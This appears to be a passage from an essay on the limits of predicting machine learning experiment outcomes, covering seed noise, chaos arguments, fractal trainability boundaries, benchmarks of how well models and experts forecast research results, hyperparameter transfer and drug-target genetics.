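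*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports both large and small effects. It tests whether training a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial data first makes it better at language later. The effect on each category of practical task had the same direction across all three seeds. But on a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a lab that ran only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

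All the models in these repeat-run studies are small compared with the leading ones. ReScraper's noise estimate comes from its smallest model because training is so expensive, and for the same reason, leading labs are unlikely to repeat their biggest runs. The effect of seed noise on the largest models is therefore much less certain.

### The argument from chaos

Repeating runs doesn't help someone who must choose an experiment before running any. For some systems, greater intelligence wouldn't help much either, according to the argument from chaos that Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson set out for AI Impacts in 2023. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecaster soon loses most of the information she started with. Each further step of the forecast requires her first measurement to be several times more precise.

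In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball moving without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. If the ball is off its intended path by a tiny distance *d*, the disk's curvature makes the ball hit the surface at an angle that is wrong by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this error, and the ball then travels at least *L* before it hits another disk. By then it is off course by at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d*, which is at least 5*d*.

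Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum physics prevents anyone from aiming much better than that, so nobody can predict the path for more than 12 bounces. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict only three or four bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine.

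Neural networks show some of the same sensitivity. Earlier researchers had found that changing a single bit in a network's starting values makes the trained networks disagree as much as changing the whole seed does. Jordan got the same result, though it depended on how long he trained. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-parameter language model's error had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting values changed and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Changing both gave 0.0082, less than the 0.0105 or so expected if the two were independent sources of noise. This fits the idea that any small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation, although five runs of each type give only rough estimates.

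In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein trained very small networks with many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Some combinations trained successfully, and others made the error grow out of control. The boundary between them showed new detail across a more than ten-billion-fold range of scales, whereas a smooth boundary would look like a straight line under enough magnification.

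A smooth line has a fractal dimension of 1, and a line so crinkled that it fills an area has a dimension of 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, and that transformers of the general type behind today's language models also have fractal-like boundaries. Near such a boundary, the results of neighbouring settings don't reliably predict whether a run will succeed. Random data order can't be the whole cause, because the pattern also appeared when the network used all its data at every step.

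The boundary isn't always fractal, but it can be even in very simple problems. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a simple ripple to a smooth training problem, and the boundary became fractal only when the ripple was rough enough.

### Averages can be predictable

One reply to the argument from chaos is that people can often predict a chaotic system's averages even when they can't predict its path. AI Impacts accepts this for relatively simple systems but notes that it can fail when the averages themselves drift unpredictably, or when the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts.

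The reply applies well to ordinary training, because a lab that adopts a method cares about its average performance. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the fully trained networks recognised one photograph, and the seed determined which ones did, but the networks' true accuracy hardly varied. Fine-tuning BERT-large seems closer to the case where the starting point decides the pattern. Someone choosing a method there may have to predict how often a run will go badly as well as how good a normal run will be.

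But a stable average may still be hard to predict. People know the usual temperature in July from past records, but a new training method has no such records. Stability lets a lab measure a method's average effect with a few runs, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could have predicted the result beforehand. So the reply rules out seed noise as a limit on taste, but F's average effect may still be impossible to learn without an experiment.

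### Avoiding chaos

Another reply is that skilled people avoid the unpredictable parts of a system. Heninger himself makes this point about pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and sends it back to them, so they rarely let it bounce among the disks. He concludes that chaos limits skill because it forces players to avoid it. His critics on LessWrong disagree, arguing that a 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit the score. One says professionals can play for days without losing a ball. A commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* adds that a good adviser would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

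Researchers can sometimes avoid noisy settings, and the fractal boundary matters little to those who can stay well away from it. When Jordan raised the learning rate, accuracy began to fall at the same point where real differences between runs appeared, so in that case a researcher could avoid the noisy settings without losing accuracy. Researchers can also favor methods that work across a wide range of settings. An engineer watching a run can lower the learning rate when the error jumps, a simple case of the quick feedback that several of Heninger's critics recommend.

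However, a pinball player already knows which ramp scores, whereas a researcher runs experiments to find out which methods work. If the best methods are among those with hard-to-predict results, she will miss them by avoiding such methods. Avoiding sensitive settings also protects her only from the effects of small changes. A new architecture is a large change, and its average effect can be hard to predict even if every run gives the same score.

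*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online post, makes a broader objection. If chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either, so anyone who expects chaos to stop an AI at about the human level has to claim that humans have already found most of the regularities in the world. According to the post, there is no principled reason to believe this. The objection is fair against arguments that use chaos theory alone to place the limit near the best humans, but it isn't evidence that many regularities remain. For machine learning experiments, how well people and models predict actual results is better evidence on that question.

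### Missing shortcuts and later discoveries

Even if chaos doesn't settle the matter, there may be questions about training that only a run can answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximate solution can be, and how much computing it needs, may be to find such solutions and run them. In their example, from the theory of data compression, there is in general no way to tell how closely a program of a given length can reproduce a string of data except by running the programs.

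Predicting how good a model a new training method will produce is a similar problem, but the theory covers every possible string of data, most of which have no pattern. Machine learning researchers work on a few highly structured problems. Genewein and colleagues warn that theoretical limits may matter little in practice. No computer can play provably perfect chess, for example, but chess programs play extremely well. They also point to scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small models and that have often, though not always, predicted the performance of much larger ones. Wherever such a formula works, there is a shortcut. It would therefore be a mistake to include a large missing-shortcut term in an estimate of the limit just because the theory allows one.

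The effect of later discoveries is even harder to measure because it may take years to appear. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. Such a shift could make years of improvements to the old architecture worthless. But they say that past gains in efficiency came largely from many small changes, and less from breakthroughs. If that continues, most experiments will succeed or fail under the methods of their time, and later discoveries will add much less uncertainty to choosing next week's experiment than to choosing a ten-year research programme.

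### Finding the cause of a surprise

Suppose the researcher has run F and seen a loss of 1% where she predicted a saving of 1%, and the noise in one comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. She can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Check whether the result itself was surprising.** If F had saved 1% as she predicted, but the method had turned out to be useless a year later, she would look for a discovery that had changed its value. Here the measured result was wrong by 2 points, so she goes on.
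2. **Repeat the comparison with fresh seeds.** Four new comparisons reduce the noise in the average to 0.5 points, a quarter of the surprise. She should leave the original run out of this average because she is checking it only because it was extreme. If the new average is close to a 1% saving, the surprise was mostly seed noise.
3. **Check the measurement.** A bug or a flawed test produces the same error in every repeat. She can use a second benchmark and ask someone else to write the code again, since a few of the ideas that Bansal and colleagues tested scored differently when another model wrote the code.
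4. **Test an explanation on new experiments.** It is easy to invent a reason for F's failure afterwards. If she thinks that F clashes with the learning rate, she should write down what will happen to F and several related ideas at other learning rates, and only then run them. If these predictions are clearly better than her old ones, she was missing some understanding.
5. **Look for a cheaper way to get the answer.** If a much smaller model shows the same loss, she could have foreseen it at a fraction of the cost. If no explanation and no cheap run predicts the result, she can treat it for now as something that only a full run could reveal. Somebody may still find a shortcut later.

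Many surprises will have more than one cause, so a lab that wants to estimate the limit should apply these steps to a large set of past experiments. It can measure the noise with repeat runs and subtract it from the variance of the results. The part of the remaining variance that no person or model can predict in advance is only an upper bound on irreducible uncertainty, because it also includes whatever nobody understands yet.

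## Testing how well people and models predict results

The most direct way to learn how predictable results are is to have people and models predict them and then check the predictions. Several groups have done this since 2025. When the task is to pick the better of two ideas, overall accuracy ranges from no better than chance to about 77%, and much of the difference comes from how each group built its test.

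### Setting up a fair test

A tester should fix the list of candidate experiments and define success before anyone makes a prediction. The list should resemble the pool that a researcher really chooses from, because almost anyone can look skilled when half the experiments are obvious failures.

The predictors must not have seen the results. People can say whether they have read the paper, but a language model may have been trained on it. Researchers usually guard against this by using experiments that finished after the model's training data ends, though unpublished experiments are safer still.

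Forecasters also have to make their predictions before the run starts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models and other forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. This skill helps someone decide when to stop a run. But by then the lab has paid for part of the experiment, and the early part of a smooth curve reveals most of the result, so scores on such a test can't replace the selection correlation.

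Finally, the tester should repeat at least a sample of the runs, because seed noise can make the worse idea win. The repeats show how often the recorded answers are wrong, which gives the noise ceiling, the score a perfect predictor would get. If 10% of the recorded winners are wrong, the ceiling is 90%, and a model that scores 77% is 13 points short of perfect instead of 23.

Jaffe and Sherburn took this last step. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same research attempt, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They measured errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. From their repeat runs, they estimated that someone who knew every experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. Models have closed about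 half of the gap between the two. The estimate of 0.211 is probably too low because it leaves out the variation from a coding model carrying out the same description in different ways, so models may be closer to the lowest achievable error than they appear.

### Twenty-five experts and a trained model

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models and human experts predict which of two research ideas will do better. The pairs of ideas came from AI conference papers, and each pair had a goal, such as finding a better jailbreak (a way to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules).

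Both ideas in a pair came from a single paper's results, so that differences between research teams would not affect the comparison. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model extracted the ideas and results, and 16 students checked its work against the papers. Over four rounds of checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. Wen and colleagues planned to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose existing training data ended in June 2024, so each of the 1,585 pairs in the final test included at least one idea from after that date.

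The human comparison used 45 pairs from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The pairs covered five topics, including reasoning and AI agents, and five researchers judged the pairs in each topic. These 25 experts had written 19 papers on average, and about two thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

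So the experts did no better than a coin. Wen and colleagues also give a score of 60% for the best expert on each topic, but they picked the best experts using the same 45 pairs. If five people toss coins over nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence of skill. The experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, which sounds like solid agreement until one works out that coin-tossers would do so 69% of the time. (Each person's own vote counts towards the majority.)

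The experts' near-chance score is weak evidence about how well good researchers choose their own experiments. They judged only 45 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%, and Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset. They also had only nine minutes and a summary of somebody else's idea, whereas a researcher choosing her next experiment has usually been working on the problem for months.

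The trained system did better, getting 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%). Wen and colleagues built it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connecting it to a program that finds and summarises related papers. On the full test, the system scored 77%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about the same, even with the same help from related papers.

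The untrained models' scores are harder to interpret than they look. Wen and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random, independently each time, would score 25%. If a model contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs and scored 52%, it would be right on 65% of the pairs it answered consistently. A score described as "near chance" may therefore reflect some skill, though not enough to match the trained system.

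They also checked whether the system was relying on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas had little effect on its predictions, and it was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. Across 289 possible shortcuts that a language model helped to identify, such as preferring the more mathematical idea, the system averaged 81% accuracy when the shortcut favoured the winner and 69% when it didn't. It seems to rely on such features a little, but if it relied on them alone, it would do much worse on the pairs where they didn't favour the winner.

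The cleanest test used 35 unpublished ideas for better ways to prompt language models, about half written by an AI system and the rest by NLP researchers. Other researchers had carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the standard method it was supposed to beat, which left 33 pairs after ties were excluded. The prediction system correctly picked the better method in 21 of them, or 63.6%.

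Nobody had put these results online, so the system can't have seen them. But 33 pairs is a very small sample. The 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 47% to 78%, and random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. If the standard method won in 21 of the 33 pairs, always picking it would have given the same score.

### A larger test from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses a larger dataset, built from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. It contains 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards, with 869 pairs set aside for testing. The scoring also counts inconsistent answers as wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 20% to 25% before fine-tuning, about what guessing would give, and 77.1% after.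 GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

The result almost exactly matches Wen and colleagues' 77%, but this test was easier in some ways. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, which removed all the close pairs. The trained model got 71% right when the gap was one standard deviation and 86% when it was two. They also split the data by idea instead of by date. No idea appeared in both training and testing, but the model could learn from other ideas from the same years, often on the same leaderboards.

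This matters because newer methods tend to win on leaderboards. By Mule and colleagues' counts, the newer idea won 72% of the test pairs whose ideas came from different years. Someone who always picked the newer idea, and guessed when both came from the same year, would be right about 67% of the time, more often than GPT-5. The descriptions contained no dates, but a model can often recognise which techniques are recent. The trained model was right on 85% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 70% of those that the older one won, so recency probably helped it but can't explain all of its correct predictions.

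Its skill carried over only partly to other material. On 705 pairs outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, it scored 46%, the same as GPT-5. The best of several other trained versions reached 49%. On Wen and colleagues' test, the best version scored 67.5%.

### Turning pairwise accuracy into a selection correlation

To compare these scores with the earlier calculations, we need to convert them into *r*. If a tester draws two experiments at random, the difference between their predicted payoffs and the difference between their actual payoffs also have a correlation of *r*. The predictor ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign.

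If predictions and payoffs follow bell curves, geometry gives the probability of this. A correlation can be drawn as two lines whose angle has *r* as its cosine, and the chance that the signs disagree is that angle divided by 180 degrees. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the predictor gets a third of the pairs wrong and two thirds right. Writing *P* for the accuracy and measuring angles in radians, the general formula is

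*r* = sin(π(*P* − 0.5))

| Accuracy on random pairs | *r* | Share of variance foreseen (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.16 | 2% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 63.6% | 0.41 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

On this conversion, Wen and colleagues' system had a correlation of about 0.75 on published ideas and 0.41 on unpublished ones, while the experts' correlation was about zero. A lab would gain much more from choosing ideas with a system at 0.75 than with one at 0.41. The 0.41 figure is very uncertain, because the interval of 47% to 78% corresponds to correlations from about −0.1 to 0.77.

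*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports another outcome test, with far more comparisons. Two models without special training tried to pick the better machine learning solution in each of 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.27. Always choosing the more complex solution was right only 50.8% of the time, so the models were not just applying that rule.

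### Correcting for wrong labels

Errors in the recorded answers pull a good predictor's score towards 50%. Suppose a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the predictor's own mistakes. The predictor gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore *P*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *P*)*e*. Solving for the true accuracy gives

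*P* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 63.6% means a true accuracy of (0.636 − 0.1)/0.8, or 67%. Correcting for these errors also raises the correlation from 0.41 to about 0.51.

A lab can estimate *e* by running every comparison twice with fresh seeds and counting how often the winner changes. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, the two runs will disagree on 18% of comparisons (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The 2.5% that the students found in the final round of checking covers mistakes in extracting results from the papers. It doesn't estimate *e*, because a correctly copied result may still have been luck. The correction is rough, since chance most often reverses close comparisons, which are also the hardest to predict.

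### Predicting the size of the effect

Bansal and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking for numerical predictions. They tested 269 ideas for changing working solutions to eight old machine learning competitions. Five models saw the code and each proposed change, then predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had the highest correlation with the actual results, about 0.70 (*R*², the squared correlation, was 0.49), and Kimi K3's had the lowest, about 0.36. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas.

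Because the ideas were new, publication bias could not affect the results. Some results were difficult to predict. For example, when GPT-6 Astra was asked for a plausible change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, it suggested penalising large weights ten times more heavily in one part of the classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

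The pool may have been easier to predict than a real one, though. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide range of outcomes, so they asked for half of the changes to be harmful. A predictor could do well largely by recognising which half an idea came from. Suppose the two halves have average effects of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a predictor can tell them apart. If its correlation within each half is 0.5, its correlation over the whole pool will be about 0.79. A lab's own candidates are all supposed to help, so the within-half correlation of 0.5 would be the relevant figure.

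Results also differed greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 for recognising toxic comments and 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and say they don't know what a perfect predictor would score. Noise in those single runs would make the measured correlations too low.

### How leakage, publication bias and easy pairs raise scores

Leakage means that information about the answer reaches the predictor. A training cut-off only partly prevents this. In Wen and colleagues' test, one of the two ideas could be older than the cut-off, so the model's training data might already show how well that idea usually performs. The summaries could leak too, because a language model wrote them from papers that contained the results. Both teams instructed the summarising model to leave the results out, and Mule and colleagues removed some that it had included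 anyway. But a summary can still describe the winning method more favourably.

Publication bias also gives away answers. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the alternatives, and they may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A predictor can therefore do well by working out which idea the paper is promoting. A lab choosing among its own candidates has no such clue, since somebody is promoting each of them. This bias would produce a drop like the one from 77% on published ideas to 63.6% on unpublished ones, although the second test is too small to show that the drop is real. Publication can also make a test harder, because papers leave out ideas so poor that their inventors soon gave up, and those failures would be easy to predict.

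Leaving out close contests inflates the estimated correlation, and this effect is simpler to calculate. If scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 would get 67% of random pairs right but about 73% of pairs with Mule and colleagues' mix of score gaps. Putting 73% into the formula would give 0.65 instead of 0.5. Correcting for this lowers the correlation implied by their 77.1% from 0.75 to about 0.59. They also counted inconsistent answers as wrong, which has the opposite effect, so 0.59 may be somewhat too low.

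### Tests of citations and expert preferences

*TastyBench*, a test of research taste, measures a paper's quality by its citation velocity (the rate at which it gains citations) rather than by experimental outcomes. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs) and ranked them by citation velocity over 15 months. They had models compare short descriptions of the papers two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at recovering the ranking, and longer descriptions hardly helped.

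Citation velocity measures how quickly other researchers cite a paper, which depends partly on how useful the idea is, but also on who wrote the paper and what was fashionable that year. A model could therefore predict experimental results very well and still predict citation velocity badly. Mahajan and colleagues call it a flawed measure, and they had no human scores to compare with.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident. Other researchers agreed with these judgements about 77% of the time. The best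 model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

This 77% should not go into the formula for *r* because nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the test can't show whether the researchers or the models were right. The figure is also imprecise. For most pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. They also had to drop some pairs because some proposals appeared in so many, and the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they dropped.

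Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time. The rate was 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, so much of the rise came from keeping only the confident judgements, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Disagreement limits how accurate these researchers can be. If two people agree on 53% of pairs and each pair has a right answer, exactly one of them is right on the other 47%, so their average accuracy can't be above 76.5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, it is about 62%. These figures don't limit how accurate a better judge could be. Perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the researchers were right either, since a whole field can share a mistaken belief.

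The reasons for the disagreement also suggest that little of it came from irreducible uncertainty. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that in 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 21%, the researchers differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which is partly a matter of values. In 23%, they had different expectations about how methods or future AI systems would behave. Experiments could most directly settle this last group of disagreements.

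### Why a low score does not show a limit

A predictor's score on a clean test sets a lower bound on how predictable the results were. A true correlation of 0.41, for example, means that at least 17% of the variance in payoffs was foreseeable with the information the predictor had. A low score doesn't show that the results were unpredictable, because a better predictor might have foreseen them.

Low scores can understate how predictable experimental results are. In Wen and colleagues' study, twenty-five experts and several of the best models available scored close to 50%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning then raised GPT-4.1's score from 51.9% to 77% on the same pairs. Even if shortcuts account for some of the improvement, the outcomes were clearly more predictable than the experts' scores implied.

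Predictors also score better when they have more information about related work. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 39% on a sample of 600 pairs when it had only the abstracts of related papers, and 53% when it had summaries of the full texts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models records of past experiments in the same research setting raised the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings by 0.27 on average. In Zhao and colleagues' test, showing models related runs cut their errors on loss curves by 39%. A lab with good records of its own experiments may therefore be able to predict considerably more than an outsider.

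The noise ceiling is an upper bound on prediction, but often a loose one. It is the score a predictor would get if it knew the true average result of every experiment, and some of those averages may be impossible to learn without running the experiments. The limit on prediction lies somewhere between the best clean score and the noise ceiling.

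## Judging how far understanding can raise the limit

Some results that nobody can predict today will become predictable as people learn more, and some never will. Tests of current predictors can't distinguish these two kinds of result. Other fields offer some guidance, because people there faced similar surprises and later found out how many had causes they could learn. Training settings, drug targets, the weather and world events all have usable records. These records probably overstate how much understanding helps, since people write more about the problems they solved than about the ones that stayed random.

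### Settings for a large model

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as its layers widened from 256 to 8,192 units. The widest network performed very badly or failed to train at the narrowest network's best rate. Labs could not afford to search for the best settings on their largest models, so they guessed from small ones and were sometimes lucky.

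The cause was a difference in scale that a researcher can correct for in advance. Suppose she wants to find the best constant by which to multiply the sum of *n* random numbers. The typical size of the sum grows with √*n*, so a constant that suits 100 numbers is ten times too large for 10,000. If she writes the constant as α/√*n* and tunes α instead, the best α hardly changes with *n*, so she can copy it from the small problem to the large one.

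A neural network has several such constants. With the usual set-up, the first training step changes a wider network's output more. Lowering the learning rate prevents this, but the parts that represent individual words were already changing at a sensible speed, and at the lower rate they hardly learn. The method in *Tensor Programs V*, called the Maximal Update Parametrization or μP, adjusts the starting values and learning rate of each type of layer to its width. Every layer then changes by about the same amount per step in a narrow network as in a wide one, so researchers can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

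"Tensor Programs V" compares the usual set-up with μP on two translation models and two sizes of BERT. With the usual set-up, copying settings from a small model made training fail in all four cases. With μP, the copied settings roughly matched the published ones on translation and beat them on BERT. The search for BERT-large's settings covered 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters, and used about as much computing in total as training BERT-large once.

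They also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, using a model 168 times smaller. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run, and the tuned model performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size. It is uncertain how much of this came from better settings, because the team's own retrained baseline mistakenly used a different way of tracking word positions, and the new model used more precise arithmetic.

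The method had limits from the start. Settings that stop a model from memorising its data did not carry over, and the best spread of starting values changed with depth (the number of layers). *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP worked well across widths for image models but not for a substantially deeper one, as expected of a theory that covers only width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) offers rules for scaling width and depth together. The best learning rate also falls as training gets longer. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) corrects for this with a cube-root rule, so a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

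Changing the optimizer, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes in its parameters, can also weaken the method. The best learning rate shifts more with width under Muon, a newer optimizer, than under the older Adam. Even so, when *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) tested Muon on a small language model, the copied rate gave nearly the lowest error possible.

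Even the original explanation was partly wrong. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in settings such as language models. For the rest of the run, weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, keeps the layers' changes in proportion. Researchers therefore had a rule that predicted well several years before they knew why it worked.

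This is the clearest case within machine learning of understanding something that had looked like chance, but it covers a narrow kind of question. A lab can know the best learning rate for a familiar recipe without knowing whether a new recipe is any good. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the best settings stop changing at quite small widths, while the model's error keeps falling as the model grows. If the error settled as quickly, nobody would need the large model. The paper doesn't explain why the settings settle sooner than the error, or give a way to tell where else this will happen.

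### Changes to the transformer

New recipes have a much worse record. Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but few are widely used. To find out why, Narang, Fedus and colleagues reimplemented dozens of them in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They used the same settings for nearly all of them, kept either parameter count or compute roughly equal where they could, and tested the models on web text, three language tasks and translation.

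Most of the changes Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful difference. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer ideas, counts about five of the original 40-plus changes as helpful, or roughly one in eight. Most of those that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same code that Narang and colleagues used.

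Faulty reimplementations are unlikely to explain the failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. Poor tuning may explain some of the failures. One variant, the Universal Transformer, had an error of 2.40 with the shared settings, compared with 2.18 for the standard model. The team then tried 25 other configurations of it, and 23 still did worse than the standard model, according to Zhao, Lu and colleagues.

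In their own study, Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 changes to a model of 1.2 billion parameters, nearly all proposed since the earlier work. (Their count of 20 includes the unmodified model.) They scored each version on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The unmodified model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across three runs. Six changes raised the score by more than twice that amount, six lowered it by more than twice that amount, and the other seven differed too little to judge.

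When 19 changes are tested, a few will look good by luck. After correcting for this, only two of the improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train with any of three seeds at 3 billion parameters. That left only Softpick, with a gain of 0.9 points in the smaller model.

Both studies measured how good a list of published ideas was. Neither team asked anyone to predict the results, so the studies don't show whether anyone can tell which methods will work. Someone with perfect judgement, given a list with one good idea in 19, would pick that one. The studies do show that an inventor's favourable results are a poor guide to how a method will do elsewhere.

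The hit rate can also stay low while understanding grows, because each successful idea joins the standard recipe and later ideas have to beat a better model. For example, Narang and colleagues found that a new activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising signals both helped, and the unmodified model that Zhao, Lu and colleagues used already contained both. Most new ideas could therefore fail whether a field was learning quickly or not at all.

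The results themselves were fairly stable. Nine of the changes finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all nine had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, with seven gains and two losses. The seven gains came out in a different order, but their scores at the smaller size had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, about the same as the seed noise, so the original order meant little. A run at 1.2 billion parameters took about a ninth of the chip time of a larger one, so a lab could have learned the direction of these effects with much less compute.

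Measurements that are easy to make can still mislead. Two changes to the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier words, raised the usual training measure of error by only 2% to 3%. But the two modified models scored 6 and 16 points below the unmodified one on the 12 tests. A researcher who relied on the error alone would have judged both changes to be only slightly worse than the original.

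A plausible cause of HybridNorm's failure is an instability that other researchers described in 2020. It worsens with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. A chooser who knew the older work might have predicted the failure. But Zhao, Lu and colleagues gave this explanation only after the runs had failed, so it is not yet a successful prediction.

### Genetic evidence for drug targets

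Drug companies have a similar hit rate, and their failures are far more expensive. Only about 10% of the programmes that reach clinical trials lead to an approved drug. Companies can use human genetics to check a target, the protein a drug acts on, before they pay for a trial. Some people are born with gene variants that make a protein more or less active. If those people get a disease less often, a drug with the same effect on the protein may help prevent or treat the disease.

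Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. An earlier estimate, based on less genetic data, was a factor of two. The advantage grows with confidence about which gene is responsible, and it hardly depends on the size of the variant's effect.

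Knowing which drug targets have genetic support is valuable, but it leaves much of the outcome unexplained. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* gives the share of drugs in development with genetic support as 15%. If 10% of all programmes succeed, the 2.6-fold advantage implies success rates of about 21% for supported targets and 8% for the rest. A company that worked only on supported targets could roughly double its success rate, but about four in five of its programmes would still fail.

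On the same figures, the correlation between genetic support and success is about 0.15, so genetic support accounts for about 2% of the variance in outcomes. A discovery can therefore double a field's hit rate while leaving almost all of the variation unexplained. Savings depend more on the hit rate than on the share of variance explained. According to one projection based on the older twofold estimate, raising the supported share of drugs from 15% to 50% would cut the direct research cost of each new drug by 22%, give or take 13 percentage points.

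Companies that use genetic evidence to choose targets may not see the full doubling. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the earlier estimates came from past drug programmes, whether or not genetic evidence had motivated them. The benefit of acting on the evidence beforehand is therefore unclear. It could also be larger than estimated, because the estimates predate the wide use of better genetic methods.

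Even a modest gain in accuracy is worth having. In Scannell and Bosley's model, raising a test's correlation by 0.1 often improved the hit rate more than screening ten times as many compounds.

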